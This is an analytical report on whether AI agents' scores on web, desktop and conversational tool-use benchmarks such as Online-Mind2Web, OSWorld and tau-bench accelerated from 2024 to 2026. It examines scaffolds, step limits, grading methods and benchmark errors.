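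Their replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. A typical task, reproduced by Steel.dev, is to find full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month. Xue and colleagues call a task easy if a person needs up to 5 steps, medium if they need 6 to 10, and hard if they need 11 or more. Agents start each attempt on a given website, with instructions not to use Google. At least two people graded every attempt from the agent's actions and screenshots, and a third settled disagreements. The crude search agent completed only 22 of 100 tasks on this benchmark.

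The grades for six agents appear below. The last column combines the medium and hard tasks.

| Agent | All tasks | Easy | Medium and hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct (with GPT-4o) | 30.7% | 60% | 19% |
| Browser Use (with GPT-4o) | 30.0% | 55% | 20% |
| Agent-E (with GPT-4o) | 28.0% | 49% | 20% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 57% | 18% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 90% | 43% |
| Operator | 61.3% | 83% | 53% |

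Browser Use fell from 89% on WebVoyager to 30% here, and OpenAI's agent fell from 87% to 61%. Xue and colleagues stress that most of the recent agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. But Steel.dev lists the model run on SeeAct's old scaffold as GPT-4o, which Browser Use and Agent-E also used. The comparison therefore shows that newer scaffolds did not help GPT-4o on these sites, but not that an agent from early 2024 could match those from the end of the year.

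Despite its title, the paper has the best evidence that agents suddenly got better at operating websites. Scores did not improve between GPT-4o in May 2024 and Claude's first computer-use model in October. By the end of February 2025, agents from two companies scored roughly twice as high. Claude 3.7 scored 27 points, or 1.1 log-odds units, higher than Claude 3.5 had about four months earlier. Chance cannot explain a difference that large on 300 tasks, and the score more than doubled on medium and hard tasks.

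Long reasoning does not seem to explain Claude's gain, because Steel.dev lists the Claude 3.7 result as a run without extended thinking. More steps don't seem to explain it either. On the tasks they completed, the agents other than Operator took about as many steps as a person. Operator took 2.6 times as many, and up to 44 minutes on the hardest tasks, and this extra effort may explain part of its score. Xue and colleagues also saw Operator recheck the task's requirements and correct its own filters, which fits OpenAI's claim that reinforcement learning taught its model to correct errors.

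### Why the two tests disagree

The most likely explanation is that WebArena's 2024 scores mainly reflect better scaffolds, while Online-Mind2Web's early 2025 scores mainly reflect better models. On WebArena, GPT-4o's score ranges from 13% to 55% depending on the scaffold. On live websites, it scored about 30% with each of three scaffolds. If specialised software had already brought agents to 57% on WebArena's sites, a model with more general skill would hardly raise the top score there, even if it did far better on unfamiliar sites. Xue and colleagues did not test any of the WebArena specialists, so nobody knows how badly those agents would have done on the live web.

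Progress looks slower when models are tested in the same scaffolds. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 12 models on Online-Mind2Web in two scaffolds, SeeAct and Browser Use. GPT-5 scored highest, with 42.3% in SeeAct. GPT-4o, released 15 months earlier, scored only about 12 points lower in the same scaffold. Claude 3.7 scored 38.3% in Browser Use, compared with 56.3% in its own computer-use set-up.

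Some of that 18-point gap may come from different grading, since Claude 3.7 scored only 47.3% in its own set-up under the automatic judge that Xue and colleagues built. The rest suggests that a model trained to work from screenshots loses part of its advantage in a scaffold it did not train with. If so, holding the scaffold fixed understates what agent training added, while comparing finished products attributes the scaffold's contribution to the model. The project has stopped adding new models, according to its live page, *Online Mind2Web*, so there is no such comparison for agents from 2026.

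The live-website results also look more like a jump than a lasting acceleration. The best human-graded score on Steel.dev's list is now 78.7%, for Yutori's Navigator. Yutori compared Navigator with Claude 4.5, so the result dates from the end of September 2025 or later. Human-graded scores have therefore risen by at most about 1.2 log-odds units a year since Operator, after a larger rise in the few months before it. The "before" period is only five months, which is too short to tell whether the underlying rate changed.

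### Current scores and who grades them

As of spring 2026, the highest scores on Online-Mind2Web are above 90%, but people did not grade them. These figures come from Steel.dev, except for Operator's automatic score.

| Agent | Score | Grading |
|---|---|---|
| Browser Use Cloud | 97.0% | Its maker's own AI judge |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 93.0% | OpenAI's AI judge; runs not public |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Agent Browser Protocol | 90.5% | Judge not stated; all 300 results public |
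| TinyFish | 90.0% | Judge not stated; all 300 runs public |
| Navigator (Yutori) | 78.7% | People (64.7% from WebJudge) |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use (Google) | 69.0% | People (57.3% from WebJudge) |
| Operator (OpenAI) | 61.3% | People (58.3% from WebJudge) |

WebJudge, the automatic judge from Xue and colleagues, uses a language model to list a task's requirements, select the relevant screenshots, and judge whether the agent met the requirements. With OpenAI's o4-mini, its verdicts matched human verdicts on 85.7% of attempts in the original study. But it can still misrank agents. Human graders scored Claude 4.0 at 61.0% and Claude 4.5 at 55.0%, while WebJudge scored them at 47.7% and 59.3%.

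The official leaderboard has stricter rules than most companies follow when they quote the benchmark. The OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University team that maintains the leaderboard, tells developers not to show WebJudge the agent's final message. It also pays outside reviewers to grade submissions. One of them, Careerflow, explains in *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* that a submission needs both a WebJudge grade and a human grade, and that the human grade counts more.

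Both the agent and the judge therefore changed between Operator's 61% and GPT-5.4's 93%. GPT-5.4 is very probably better, since it would still be well ahead if its score were 15 points too high. But a rate of progress calculated from those two scores would be unreliable.

### Do the objections undermine the gains?

Human reviews for *AgentRewardBench* (2025) found that WebArena's checkers wrongly failed more attempts than they wrongly passed. An answer can pass by containing the right words among wrong ones, and reviewers agreed with only 79% of the successes that the checkers had passed. But the reviewers judged that Claude 3.7 had succeeded in 55.1% of its attempts, while the checkers passed 30.8%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 42.3% and 25.6%. The checkers thus shrank a 13-point gap between the newer and older model to 5 points. The samples were small, but if that pattern holds more widely,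 WebArena's record understates recent progress.

Most of the excitement over WebVoyager, where gentic.news now lists a top score of 97.1%, comes from how easy its tasks are. Easy tasks don't account for the jump on Online-Mind2Web, because scores rose on the harder tasks too.

Live websites also change over time, which can break tasks or make their answers outdated. WebArena avoids this by using copies of sites. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from the older Mind2Web collection, 47% no longer worked or had outdated answers. They promise to replace tasks that break in Online-Mind2Web with others of similar difficulty, so an agent tested in 2026 may face a somewhat different set of tasks from the one Operator faced.

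Many published scores also come from a single run. On a desktop benchmark, Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times and found that its score varied by about 1.8 points. Variation of that size makes the ranking of WebArena's top four agents uncertain, but it is too small to explain a 27-point gain.

Defenders of the benchmarks can reply that scores also rise on corrected tests. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 WebArena tasks, repaired faulty checks and clarified ambiguous instructions. Using the AgentOccam scaffold, GPT-5 scored about 70% on the corrected version, while GPT-4 Turbo had scored 45.7% on the original. That is a gain of about one log-odds unit, though the revision may have made some tasks easier to pass. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, counts short web tasks among the areas of "substantial, credible progress" but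 warns that some score increases come from fixing earlier measurement errors.

The reply is convincing about whether agents improved, but it doesn't settle whether they improved faster. That would require running models from 2023 and early 2024 on the corrected tests too. Newer benchmarks also lack results from those older models. *WebArena-Pro* has 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, and its best agent, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 37.0% of them within 50 steps. That leaves plenty of room to measure future progress, but not to compare it with progress before reasoning models and reinforcement learning on agent tasks.

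## Did agents that operate desktop computers improve faster?

On OSWorld, the main desktop benchmark, the best score for a single model rose from 12% in April 2024 to 86% in August 2026. Progress was about twice as fast after October 2024 as before when measured in percentage points, but about a third faster in log-odds, which could be due to chance. The comparison rests on very few scores from 2024, and later agents were allowed more steps, used better scaffolds and were tested on corrected tasks.

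### What OSWorld measures

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks for agents on a computer running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Most come from forums, tutorials and the researchers' own daily work. The tasks use ordinary programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. In one task, the agent has to duplicate the last two slides of an open presentation. Of the 369 tasks, 101 involve more than one program.

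Each task starts partway through the work, with files in place and windows open. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 functions to check the final state of the machine, because a test that checks whether a cookie was deleted can't check whether a slide was edited correctly. Thirty tasks are deliberately impossible, as are some in WebArena.

Computer science students who had not seen the OSWorld tasks or the software before completed 72.36% of the tasks, taking a median of 112 seconds per task. On a sample of 100 WebArena tasks, they completed 88%, with a median of 35 seconds. Epoch AI, which reviewed OSWorld task by task, assumes that the students failed because of a mixture of unclear instructions, low motivation and broken tasks. Agents could therefore score higher than the students did.

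The best model in the original paper, GPT-4 limited to 15 steps, scored 12.24%. It read only the accessibility tree, a text list of the items on the screen with their names, positions and sizes, so it could copy a button's coordinates instead of finding the button in a picture. Most later agents work from screenshots, and the best score in the paper from screenshots alone was 5.80%. Xie and colleagues found that models working from images often clicked in the wrong place, repeated themselves and could not cope with unexpected windows.

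### The record since April 2024

The scores below are for single models. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores come from LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only* and *OSWorld Extended*, and the scores from January 2025 to April 2026 come from Steel.dev's *OSWorld*. The last score is from an official run listed in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the OSWorld maintainers' results workbook. "Revised" means OSWorld-Verified, the corrected version that the maintainers released in July 2025.

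| Date | Model | Version | Step limit | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 (accessibility tree) | Original | 15 | 12.2% | −1.97 |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original | Not stated | 14.9% | −1.74 |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with more steps | Original | Not stated | 22.0% | −1.27 |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's computer-using agent | Original | 50 | 32.6% | −0.73 |
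| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Revised | 100 | 61.4% | 0.46 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Revised | Not stated | 66.3% | 0.68 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Revised | Not stated | 72.7% | 0.98 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Revised | Not stated | 79.6% | 1.36 |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Revised | 100 | 86.0% | 1.82 |

A rival agent's developers reported the figure for OpenAI's agent, using a 50-step limit. OpenAI's own launch score used a different step limit. Alibaba reports a score of 86.1% for its Qwen3.8-Max, the same as Fable 5's.

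Agents that combine several models or add special software often reached similar scores sooner. CoACT-1, which can write code as well as click, reached 60.8% in August 2025, almost two months before Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out. The official record for any kind of agent is 90.2%, set in July 2026 by Intelligence Indeed's agent, which also writes code.

### The rates on both scales

| Period | Scores | Points per year | Log-odds per year |
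|---|---|---|---|
| April to October 2024 | 12.2% to 22.0% | 19 | 1.4 |
| October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.0% to 61.4% | 42 | 1.8 |
| September 2025 to April 2026 | 61.4% to 79.6% | 34 | 1.7 |
| October 2025 to August 2026, official runs only | 62.9% to 86.0% | 31 | 1.7 |

In percentage points, the yearly gain more than doubled after October 2024 and then fell back somewhat. In log-odds, it rose from 1.4 to 1.8 and stayed close to that. Most of the apparent speed-up therefore comes from measuring in percentage points. The remaining increase, about 0.5 log-odds a year before rounding, is roughly one standard error if the tasks are a random sample of desktop work. Using CoACT-1's score instead of Sonnet 4.5's would raise the 1.8 to 2.2, still within two standard errors of 1.4.

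The last row of the table is the most reliable of the four because the maintainers ran both models themselves, with the same 100-step limit. There is no comparable result for 2024.

The "before" rate is much less certain than the others because it is based on one score from April 2024 and one from October, and there are two reasonable choices for each.

| April 2024 score | October 2024 score | Log-odds per year, April to October 2024 | Log-odds per year, October 2024 to September 2025 |
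|---|---|---|---|
| 12.2% (accessibility tree) | 14.9% | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 12.2% (accessibility tree) | 22.0% (more steps) | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 5.8% (screenshots) | 14.9% | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 5.8% (screenshots) | 22.0% (more steps) | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Depending on which pair of scores is used, progress became more than five times as fast or slowed by over a third. The fairest pair is probably 5.8% and 14.9%, since both agents worked from screenshots alone and the second did not have the larger step allowance. Using that pair, progress sped up by about a fifth, and Sonnet 4.5's 100 steps could easily account for that increase.

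Neither break date allows a reliable comparison. The only scores in this series before 12 September 2024 come from the original paper, so there is no earlier rate to compare with. On 1 January 2025 the record was still Claude's 22.0%. Measured from GPT-4's 12.2%, the rate appears to double, from 1.0 log-odds units a year before the break to 2.0 between the break and August 2026. But OpenAI's agent came out three weeks after the break. Interpolating between Claude's score and the agent's 32.6% puts the record at about 30% on 1 January and changes the rates to 1.6 and 1.7, so the apparent doubling depends on a three-week difference in one release date. In percentage points a year, the rates before and after the break are 14 and 41 without interpolation, and 25 and 35 with it.

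### How much the step limit matters

XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld, reran many agents when it revised the benchmark, testing each at several step limits (*Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, 2025). It later did the same for some newer models. Yutori lists the results.

| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
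| OpenAI's computer-using agent | 26.0% | 31.3% | 30.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |

Fifteen steps is a tight limit. Most OSWorld tasks need fewer than ten clicks or keystrokes, according to an analysis that Epoch AI cites, but about 12% need more than 20. An agent that takes one action per step cannot finish those within the limit, and any agent needs a few extra steps to recover from mistakes.

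Newer Claude models make better use of a long run. Raising the step limit from 15 to 100 raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 0.4 log-odds units and Sonnet 4.5's by 0.8. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba, only rose from 4.4% to 5.0%. GPT-4 probably would not have scored much above 12% in 2024 with more steps either. The ability to use 100 steps productively is itself progress, so it would be wrong to subtract the whole effect of the higher limit from later gains.

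Still, the step limit affects the measured rate of improvement. Between the versions of Claude dated 19 February and 29 September 2025, scores rose by 1.8 log-odds units a year with a limit of 100 steps, but by only 1.2 with a limit of 15. About a third of the 100-step rate came from gains that appear only in runs longer than 15 steps.

The 15-step scores also suggest that progress was fastest before Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best screenshot agent in the original paper scored 5.8%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 27.1% ten months later, a gain of 2.1 log-odds units a year. The rate from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5 was 1.2 units a year. This would fit a jump around the start of 2025, like the one on live websites, followed by slower gains. But the timing is tentative because the 5.8% comes from the original tasks and the other two scores come from the revised ones.

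### Reasoning or practice with computers?

OSWorld separates the effect of stronger reasoning from the effect of training on computer use more clearly than the web benchmarks do, because OpenAI built its computer-using agent from GPT-4o. Using only screenshots and at most 15 steps, GPT-4o scored 5.0% in the original tests, and the agent built from it scored 26.0%. o3 scored 9.1%. It is a much stronger reasoning model than GPT-4o, but XLANG Lab describes models like it as not specifically trained for computer use.

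Training on computer use therefore seems to have mattered far more than long reasoning at this limit. It raised GPT-4o's score by about 1.9 log-odds units, while o3 scored only about 0.6 higher than GPT-4o. The comparison isn't exact because GPT-4o was tested on the original version of the benchmark. OpenAI's training also combined demonstrations with reinforcement learning, and these scores don't show how much each contributed.

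o3's low score hides how well it could plan. When researchers paired it with Jedi-7B, a small model that finds the right place on the screen to click, the pair scored 51.0% at 100 steps, against 23.0% for o3 alone. o3 evidently often knew what to do and could not hit the button. That is roughly the weakness that Xie and colleagues had described a year earlier, and it explains why frameworks built on o3 led the table in the summer of 2025 while o3 itself sat near the bottom. Long reasoning contributed a lot once something else did the clicking.

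Models also learned to operate computers from recordings of people using them. XLANG Lab attributes the success of UI-TARS and OpenCUA, the best models with published training details at the time, mainly to large collections of these recordings. The clearest example of reinforcement learning is TheAGI's OSAgent. According to Steel.dev, the company trained it by reinforcement learning on OSWorld's own virtual machines, among other environments, and reported a score of 76.3% in October 2025. No officially tested agent matched that score until April 2026. However, the score is unverified, and gains from training in the test's own environment may not carry over to other computers.

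### A benchmark that kept changing

By July 2025 many OSWorld tasks no longer worked as intended. Websites had changed their layouts or started blocking automated visitors, and booking dates had passed. Other faults had been there from the start. One task asked the agent to double-space two paragraphs, but the checker was too strict about the empty line between them. Another asked for a custom background in the code editor VS Code. The maintainers had marked it impossible, but an agent could do it by installing an extension.

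About ten people spent two months on more than 300 such reports. XLANG Lab says it mostly changed the checkers, to keep scores comparable, and reworded tasks only when it had to. But Epoch AI says the revision changed most of the instructions as well as the checkers, and that the maintainers have changed about 10% of the instructions again since then. On the benchmark's official page, *OSWorld*, XLANG Lab tells developers to compare new runs with the revised results. It also lets them leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, so some scores cover 361 tasks and others 369.

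Both sets of changes could create a false upward trend. Most of the faults XLANG Lab describes made agents fail when they should have passed, or made a task impossible, so repairs would raise later scores even if agents stayed the same. The few available checks do not show a large effect. OpenAI's agent scored 32.6% at 50 steps on the original version and 31.3% on the revised one. But different people ran the two tests, and an agent at this level fails most tasks because of its own mistakes. Repaired checkers would help a stronger agent more, so some of the rise above 60% may come from the repairs.

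The other faults that Epoch AI found distort the trend in different ways.

- **Live websites.** About 10% of tasks depend on live data from the internet. In one, the agent has to find the cheapest hotel in New York on TripAdvisor, and the checker looks for items at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the site would make the task unpassable. Scores can drift down as sites change and jump up again after a repair.
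- **Serious errors.** About 10% of tasks have errors that make them invalid. For example, one asks for a hire car "from the 10th to the 11th" and fails any agent that does not also set both times to noon. Like WebArena's broken checks, these errors tend to hide recent progress.
- **Tasks that need little clicking.** About 15% of tasks need only a terminal, where the agent types commands. In a further 30%, the agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and short programs. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install software for editing spreadsheets from code, which is not how most people fill in a table. The gains on these tasks are real, but they may be gains in programming.

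Programming is the most likely reason to misread the scores, because reasoning models improved most at it. Programming skill helps on nearly half the benchmark, so scores could rise by several points even if agents got no better at handling windows and menus.

If errors make 5% of tasks impossible, the log-odds rates for the first two periods become 1.4 and 1.9, and the rate for the official runs becomes 2.1. That looks a little more like an acceleration, though a slow one. The highest possible score must be above 90%, since one agent has already scored 90.2%.

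Changes to the scaffold, the software around the model, had an effect at least as large. Anthropic first reported 79.6% for Claude Mythos Preview and later 85.4% with a revised scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% in the official run and 78.5% with Anthropic's revised set-up. Notes on a related model's result mention a repaired zoom tool and room for 128,000 tokens a turn. These differences amount to 0.3 to 0.4 log-odds units, or two to three months of progress at the recent rate. With the later Mythos score, the rate of progress from September 2025 to April 2026 would be 2.4 log-odds units a year instead of 1.7.

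### Longer tasks: OSWorld 2.0

Once agents passed 80%, the original tasks could measure little further improvement. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, replaced them in June with 108 new ones. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as before.

In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the company's guide and looks for the right amounts among receipts, emails and bank records. It has to find the employee's details in an earlier claim, and it should ask the user about a discrepancy. While it is working, a new email changes what the claim should contain. As in WebArena, the researchers host all 31 websites themselves, including the email and banking services.

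Tasks of this kind have about 27 checkpoints on average, and the benchmark reports two scores. Full completion is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed. Only full completion resembles the original OSWorld score. At launch, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of tasks but had a partial score of 54.8%.

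The latest results come from several testers who used different versions and rules. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, Muse Spark 1.3 and Claude Opus 5 come from *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's partners. The Fable 5.1 result comes from Steel.dev and the Astra result from OpenAI.

| Model | Fully completed | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | Launch tests |
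| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Launch tests |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Claude Opus 5, lower listing | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Claude Opus 5, higher listing | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic's modified tasks and grading |
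| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | Only tasks that work offline |

GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is a partial score, so it is not comparable to the 86% on the older benchmark. Opus 5 had a partial score of 70.2% on the same offline tasks. Agents with partial scores around 70% have fully completed between 30% and 40% of tasks.

Snorkel AI lists Opus 5 twice at the same setting, with scores 13 points apart, and doesn't explain the gap. An August release of the benchmark changed tasks and grading, so the two listings may come from different releases. The higher score, 44.33%, also doesn't match a whole number of tasks out of 108, so it is probably an average of several runs or leaves some tasks out. Muse Spark 1.3 has a similar problem, as Meta's own figure for full completion is 32.0%. The results support only a rough estimate that the best agents now finish between about a third and slightly under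 half of these tasks.

Even the lower figure for Opus 5 is well above Opus 4.8's 20.6%. On the older benchmark, both models scored 83.4%, although in different scaffolds. The recent clustering of models between 80% and 86% therefore reflects the limited room for improvement left on the old tasks more than the agents' abilities.

Task length remains the main obstacle. In the launch tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes most failures to agents losing track of constraints, missing messages or not checking their work. It attributes few to clicking in the wrong place, which was the typical failure in 2024.

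OSWorld 2.0 can't be used to estimate the missing earlier rate of improvement, because a model from 2024 would almost certainly have completed none of its tasks. Even Qwen 3.7-Plus, which scored 73.3% on the older benchmark in May 2026, completed only three of the 108 (2.8%).

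## Did agents that use tools in conversation improve faster?

Agents improved faster at simulated customer service after September 2024 than before it. On tau-bench, the main test of tool use in conversation, the best models of mid-2024 scored only 3 to 6 points higher than a model from mid-2023. By February 2025 the top score had risen another 19 to 21 points. On the original airline tasks it then seems to have levelled off, which looks more like a jump than a lasting acceleration. The top score on a newer test, set in telecom support, rose from 49% to 97% within about two months of the test's publication, but the models tested at launch were all from 2025.

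### What tau-bench measures

The software company Sierra published *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) in June 2024. The benchmark simulates a shop with 1,000 orders and 115 tasks, and an airline with 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks. The shop and the airline each have their own written policy.

In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Her instructions, which the agent cannot see, add that if she can do only one of the two, she prefers the one that saves more money and wants to know both amounts. The only correct change to the records is the return. The agent passes if it makes that change and no other, and if its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. In symbols, the reward is

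$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where the first factor is 1 if the final database matches the stored one exactly, the second is 1 if the agent gave all the required information, and each is otherwise 0. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a pass does not prove good conduct. An agent that returns the bottle without first asking the customer to confirm breaks the policy and still passes.

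The retail and airline tasks test somewhat different skills. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's prompt, its retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, but its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. Common sense is mostly enough for the retail tasks, while the airline tasks depend on particular rules about baggage, refunds and ticket classes that an agent could not guess.

### Succeeding every time

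A company that deploys a customer-service agent cares whether it handles the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

This is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no failure. For example, with 8 successes in 10 attempts, pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%.

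An agent with an 80% chance of completing every task has a pass^8 of 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%. An agent that always completes four-fifths of the tasks and always fails the rest has the same average success, but its pass^8 is 80%. Real agents fall in between. GPT-4o averaged 61% on retail tasks, with a pass^8 of just under 25%. If its chance had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it completed some tasks reliably and others inconsistently.

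### Retail and airline scores since 2023

The series below shows average success because that is what developers mostly report. Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o with function calling, which OpenAI introduced in June 2023, so their version of GPT-4 dates from then or later. The scores for both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, the o1 scores from OpenAI (2024), and the Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores from Anthropic's account of a "think" tool, a scratchpad the model can use between actions.

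The later scores are less certain. OpenAI reports o3's retail score in a chart. The compilation AI Stats lists GPT-5's scores on tau²-bench, which succeeded tau-bench and has corrected tasks. LLM Stats' *TAU-bench Retail* and *TAU-bench Airline* list Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the original benchmark, but its scores probably come from tau²-bench too. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* gives GPT-5.1's score from the company's own runs.

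| Date | Model | Version | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-4 | Original | 56.5% | 33.0% |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Original | 61.2% | 35.2% |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original | 62.6% | 36.0% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | Original | 69.2% | 46.0% |
| December 2024 | o1 | Original | 73.5% | 54.2% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with "think" tool | Original | 81.2% | 57.0% |
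| April 2025 | o3 | Original | 70.4% | – |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Successor | 81% | 63% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Probably successor | 86.2% | 70.0% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Successor | – | 80.0% |

The next table gives yearly rates before and after each break date. The "after" period ends with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last model with scores on both sets of tasks.

| Break date and start of series | Retail, points | Retail, log-odds | Airline, points | Airline, log-odds |
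|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024, from GPT-4 | 5 and 23 | 0.2 and 1.3 | 2 and 33 | 0.1 and 1.4 |
| 12 September 2024, from GPT-4o | 4 and 23 | 0.2 and 1.3 | 2 and 33 | 0.1 and 1.4 |
| 1 January 2025, from GPT-4 | 11 and 17 | 0.5 and 1.1 | 14 and 21 | 0.6 and 0.9 |
| 1 January 2025, from GPT-4o | 19 and 17 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 30 and 21 | 1.2 and 0.9 |

With the break set at September, progress is several times faster after it than before on both scales. Part of that difference comes from the gap between the June and October versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Interpolating between them, with GPT-4 as the starting point, gives log-odds rates of about 0.4 a year before the break and 1.1 after it for retail, and 0.3 and 1.1 for airline. Progress is still about three times as fast after the break, a larger acceleration than on WebArena or OSWorld.

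With the January date, the result depends on which model the series starts with. If it starts with GPT-4, the rate of improvement on retail tasks roughly doubles in log-odds, and the rate on airline tasks rises by about two-thirds. If it starts with GPT-4o, the retail rate hardly changes and the airline rate falls, because most of the rapid gains came in the last three months of 2024.

The early rate is also uncertain. The scores of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ by less than two airline tasks. AgentWiki lists GPT-4o at 42.0% on the airline tasks, while the original paper reports 35.2%. If the 42.0% result dates from before September 2024, the airline rates become 0.3 and 1.1, the same as with interpolation.

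The overall record can also hide fast progress at a single company. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model in early 2024, scored 45.1% on retail tasks in Anthropic's tests. Less than four months later, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.6%. That gain came entirely before the break, and it raised the overall record only a little because Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI.

### Did reasoning or agent training cause the jump?

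The first large gain came from a model that did not reason at length. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained on a few simple computer programs, scored 10 points higher than its predecessor on the airline tasks. o1 then scored 8 points higher than the upgraded Sonnet, although OpenAI did not say it had trained o1 on agent tasks. OpenAI did train o3 by reinforcement learning on tool use, but o3 scored 3 points below o1 on retail tasks, a difference of about four tasks that could be due to chance. Still, as on WebArena, the first general models with this training did not set records by a wide margin.

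Anthropic's tests of the "think" tool are better evidence that training in reasoning helped. On the airline tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 37.0% without the tool. With the tool, and a prompt that showed it how to list the relevant rules and check its plan against them, it scored 57.0%. Turning on the model's built-in long reasoning helped less, taking it to 41.2%. (The table in Anthropic's post gives slightly different figures from the text, 33.2% and 58.4%, for the first two results.)

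In June 2024, Yao and colleagues gave agents a similar "think" function, but it did not raise their scores. They suggested that models of the time had not been trained in that kind of reasoning. The gain of about 20 percentage points from a scratchpad in early 2025 fits that explanation, although Anthropic's prompt was also better suited to the task. About a fifth of the airline tasks were therefore solved in February 2025 only with the scaffold's help.

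### What happens when one group runs every model?

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, maintained by Princeton researchers, ran many models on the original tasks. In April 2025, its page *TAU-bench Retail* listed GPT-4o at 62.6%, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 68.7%, o1 at 71.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 72.2%. The gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about 10 points, half the gap in the makers' own figures. Agents still improved, but a good part of the gain in the makers' figures probably came from prompts and tools that each maker had fitted to its own model.

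Progress on the airline tasks stopped. *TAU-bench Airline* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and o4-mini, from April, as tied for first at 56%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% and GPT-5 48%, although both came out in August. With 50 tasks and one run each, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so GPT-5 may well be as good as the leaders. But a model that had improved at the 2024 rate should have beaten them. If the record on the original tasks stayed at 57% until September 2025, the rate of improvement on the airline tasks after January falls from 0.9 log-odds units a year to less than 0.2.

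The scaffold also affects these results, in different directions for different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% in a scaffold built for tau-bench and 56% in a general-purpose one, according to *Claude-3.7 Sonnet (February 2025)*. o4-mini scored 56% in the tau-bench scaffold and 18% in another run at the same reasoning setting. In December 2025 the Princeton researchers withdrew all results from a third scaffold after finding that its worked examples included tasks from the test.

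### Faulty tasks and their repair

An agent can pass some airline tasks by doing nothing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returns only empty responses, and it scored 38%. When a customer asks for something the policy forbids, the right outcome is often an unchanged database, so an empty response passes the same check as a justified refusal.

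GPT-4o, with 35.2%, therefore scored lower than an agent that did no work, even though it completed some tasks that require a change. A low airline score is a poor measure of how many customers an agent can help, and a model could gain several points just by acting less rashly. The retail record rose over the same months, so this fault is less likely to explain the whole jump.

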